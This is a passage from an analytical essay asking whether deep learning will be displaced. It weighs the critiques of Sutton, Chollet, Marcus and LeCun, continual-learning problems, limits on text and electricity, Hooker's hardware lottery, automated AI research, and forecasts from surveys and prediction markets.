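In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that LLMs imitate what people write and don't learn from the results of their own actions. He wants systems that pursue goals and keep learning while in use. He also expects LLMs to run out of human data and be outperformed by systems that get their data from experience, which would make LLMs another example of his "bitter lesson".

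Continuing to train a network can overwrite its older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The network can also lose its ability to learn. In a 2024 study by Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues, networks learned to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart, then two others, and so on. An earlier version of the study reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with a single layer of weights.

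One reason is that ReLU units can die. If a unit's total is negative for every input, its output and slope are always zero, so gradient descent never changes it again. The researchers largely solved the problem by replacing a few little-used units with new random ones at regular intervals. They concluded that gradient descent needs a source of random variation to sustain learning. This resembles a small amount of evolution inside a network, but the network still learns mainly by backpropagation.

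Commercial systems mostly avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and keeping notes, as Astra does between moves. Notes work well for facts and plans but may work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. *The Post-Transformer Era* describes a design with a long-term memory that so far works only in a model of about 1.3 billion weights, and says nobody has worked out how such a model should decide what to remember.

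A fair test would put a system in a real job for six months without retraining its weights. If it had stopped making its early mistakes by the end, the limit would matter little in practice, even if the improvement came from notes rather than changed weights. ARC-AGI-3 can't test this because its games are short.

### Text and electricity

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, warned in December 2024 that computing power was still growing but the supply of text was not, because there is only one internet. Epoch AI has estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If training datasets kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2027.

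If text runs short, developers can reuse it, add video or have models generate examples. Reinforcement learning also needs less human text when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. A shortage would therefore hurt most in areas where computers can't check the answers.

Electricity is a firmer limit. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025, would need about 145,000 H100 chips if it lasted 100 days and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a realistic speed for training. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the run would draw about 0.2 gigawatts. If computation grows fivefold a year and chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, a run four years later would need about 33 gigawatts, or 7% of average US electricity use. Growth would probably have to slow by about 2030.

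However, deep learning could grow more slowly without being replaced. A power shortage would favour a rival only if the rival needed less power. Hooker, whose argument about hardware is discussed below, notes that the human brain uses about as much energy as an electric shaver, but known methods of emulating a brain on a computer would not be as efficient.

### What the critics would replace

| Critic | Neural networks | Gradient descent | Main change |
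|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Keep for perception and intuition | Keep for those parts | Search for new programs as problems arise |
| Marcus | Keep | Keep | Add symbols and explicit models of the world |
| LeCun | Keep | Keep | Predict abstract summaries of the world, mainly from video |
| Sutton | Keep | Keep, with additions | Learn continually from actions and their results |

Chollet is the only one of the four who comes close to wanting a replacement, though his statements differ. In his chapter, he calls program synthesis, the automatic search for programs that fit examples, the "complement" of deep learning. But in April 2026 Ndea, a company he co-founded, described its aim as "An alternative to Deep Learning itself", which it calls Symbolic Descent.

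His approach is also the closest to genetic programming. In *The future of deep learning*, a 2017 post on The Keras Blog, he predicted that models would become more like programs and that backpropagation would no longer be enough to train them. He suggested alternatives including genetic algorithms and evolution strategies. The recent chapter still lists genetic search as one way to find programs, and proposes using deep networks to guide it.

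If LeCun or Sutton is right, today's LLMs could lose their lead to another kind of deep network, but that would not strengthen the case for genetic programming or brain emulation.

### Why suitable chips matter

Even if a better method exists, it may not replace deep learning. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

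Her main example is deep learning itself, whose core ideas existed for decades before graphics chips made them practical. In the 1980s and 1990s, specialised AI machines were mostly used for symbolic programs, and demand was too low to fund chips designed for neural networks. Graphics chips greatly reduced the hardware needed. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

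Software had a similar effect. For decades, AI researchers worked mainly in LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. Convenient tools for neural networks became common only in the 2000s.

Deep learning now benefits from the same effect. Hooker describes capsule networks, an image recognition design meant to handle rotated objects and the relations between their parts better than convolution. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. Both designs are neural networks, so the effect also protects the leading kind of deep network from competing kinds.

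Hooker acknowledges that the argument is weakened by the fact that nobody can rerun history with different chips. Neural networks are a memorable case because they eventually succeeded. Many other neglected ideas would probably have failed on any hardware.

Some of her own doubts about deep learning have also held up better than others. In 2020 she compared trying to reach human intelligence through larger networks to building "a ladder to the moon", and noted that nearly doubling an image network's weights had raised its accuracy by less than two points. Deep learning has since come much further than that comparison suggested it would.

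### Tools, money and borrowed ideas

A small advantage is rarely enough to overcome a poor fit with the hardware. Suppose a rival method needs a third as many operations as a transformer but uses only 5% of a chip's peak speed, where the transformer uses 40%. The rival takes about 2.7 times as long. Its supporters could design their own chip, which Hooker said typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million. If deep networks kept getting 2.7 times more efficient each year, as estimated earlier for language models, they would be 7 to 20 times more efficient by the time the chip was ready. The rival would lose its threefold advantage unless it improved almost as fast with far fewer people working on it.

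Investors have reason to reinforce deep learning's lead. Hooker notes that a chip makes economic sense only if it stays in use for more than three years, so designers choose operations they are confident people will still need. Researchers then choose methods that run well on those chips, which makes the designers' choice less risky.

Researchers can also add a rival method's best ideas to the leading one. AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, a technique from older game-playing programs, and AlphaEvolve combines them with evolutionary search. Researchers have also improved transformers by borrowing from competing architectures. Standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Some newer models reduce the work by learning which tokens to ignore.

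Other approaches can also borrow from deep learning. Stockfish, a leading chess program, began with search and hand-written rules and later added a neural network, as Sublime describes. A program search like Chollet's might one day use deep learning in the same way, as one component of a system that relies mainly on other methods. Genetic programming could more plausibly succeed this way than by beating neural networks without their help.

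### What a challenger would have to show

TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (2026) attributes the transformer's lead to its "scaling story", meaning that it improves unusually smoothly with more data, weights and computation. A rival architecture therefore has to show gains that continue as computation grows, which a single good result on a small model can't show. Training a 1.3-billion-weight model on 20 tokens per weight, for example, takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while the largest run that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025 took 2.5 million times as much.

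A convincing test would need smaller runs at several scales, tasks chosen beforehand, and similar effort spent on tuning each method. It would count the computation used to answer questions as well as to train, because a method that takes little computation to train can use a lot in a long search for answers. It should also report results both per dollar on existing chips and per operation. Better hardware might be worthwhile for a method that leads only per operation, but there is little reason to give a larger budget to one that leads on neither measure.

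The most likely challengers are other neural networks. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, betting that someone will find a design "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". Dubach also cites a proof that the computation attention requires must grow quadratically with input length, but the proof depends on an unproven conjecture and applies only to methods that calculate something close to standard attention.

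### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do some AI research, which could either strengthen deep learning's position or help find its successor. Alberto reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training is the tuning stage after a model has been trained to predict text. This work improves deep networks directly, and it suits automation because developers can score each attempt on existing tests.

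The companies that own the AI systems most capable of doing research also own enormous numbers of chips for deep learning, and will mostly want improvements they can use immediately. The AI literature these systems were trained on is also largely about neural networks. Both facts suggest that automated research will further entrench deep learning.

But automated research also makes neglected ideas easier to try. A person may need months to write fast code for an unusual method, which is one reason researchers stick to familiar methods. An AI programmer could write such code for hundreds of methods. Testing one method at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP in total. One per cent of the compute used in the largest training run estimated by September 2025 would be enough for about 450 such tests.

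A search like this would find only methods that show promise at modest scale. It couldn't speed up chip manufacturing much, and someone would still have to decide that a strange method with mediocre early scores deserved more computation. In the next few years, automated research will probably produce more improvements to deep networks than alternatives to them. A real alternative should become more likely as testing one takes fewer resources, because most rivals have had little attention.

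### Forecasts about methods

In the best-known survey on the future of current methods, from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that over 60% thought a system with human-like reasoning would need symbolic methods. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) reports that a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the survey from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and also sought the wider community's views.

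van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, gives the total as 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, so fewer people may have answered this question. They also answered before most of the progress on ARC-AGI. More importantly, the wording concerns scaling. Someone who expects AGI from a deep network with a new design or a new form of training could also answer "very unlikely".

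In the same survey, 35% of those who answered agreed that artificial evolution is a promising route to embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world through a body (AAAI, 2025). Only 31% of respondents, about 147 people, chose that topic, and the panel warns that they were self-selected.

Two researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have bet on a narrower question. Frankle is betting that a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, and Rush is betting that it won't. The terms of the bet are from Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*

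On Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, traders gave Frankle's side a 64% chance. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) asks about the same date and showed 98%, from 19 forecasters. The two figures may come from different times, and neither market is large. The higher figure looks closer to the truth because the leading models of November 2026 are apparently still transformers. The main uncertainty may be whether "Transformer-like" includes models that mix attention with other kinds of layers.

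Traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 63% chance that the most capable public multimodal model (one that handles images or sound as well as text) at the end of 2027 will use a "transformer-like architecture". The question's creator alone decides the answer, and the rules count a model only if attention is at its core. Few people had traded on the question, so the figure is weak evidence of expert opinion.

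None of these questions is about whether the first AGI will use deep learning. Rush could win his bet because of a new kind of neural network, and most of the AAAI respondents could be right about scaling even if the first AGI were a deep network trained in a new way.
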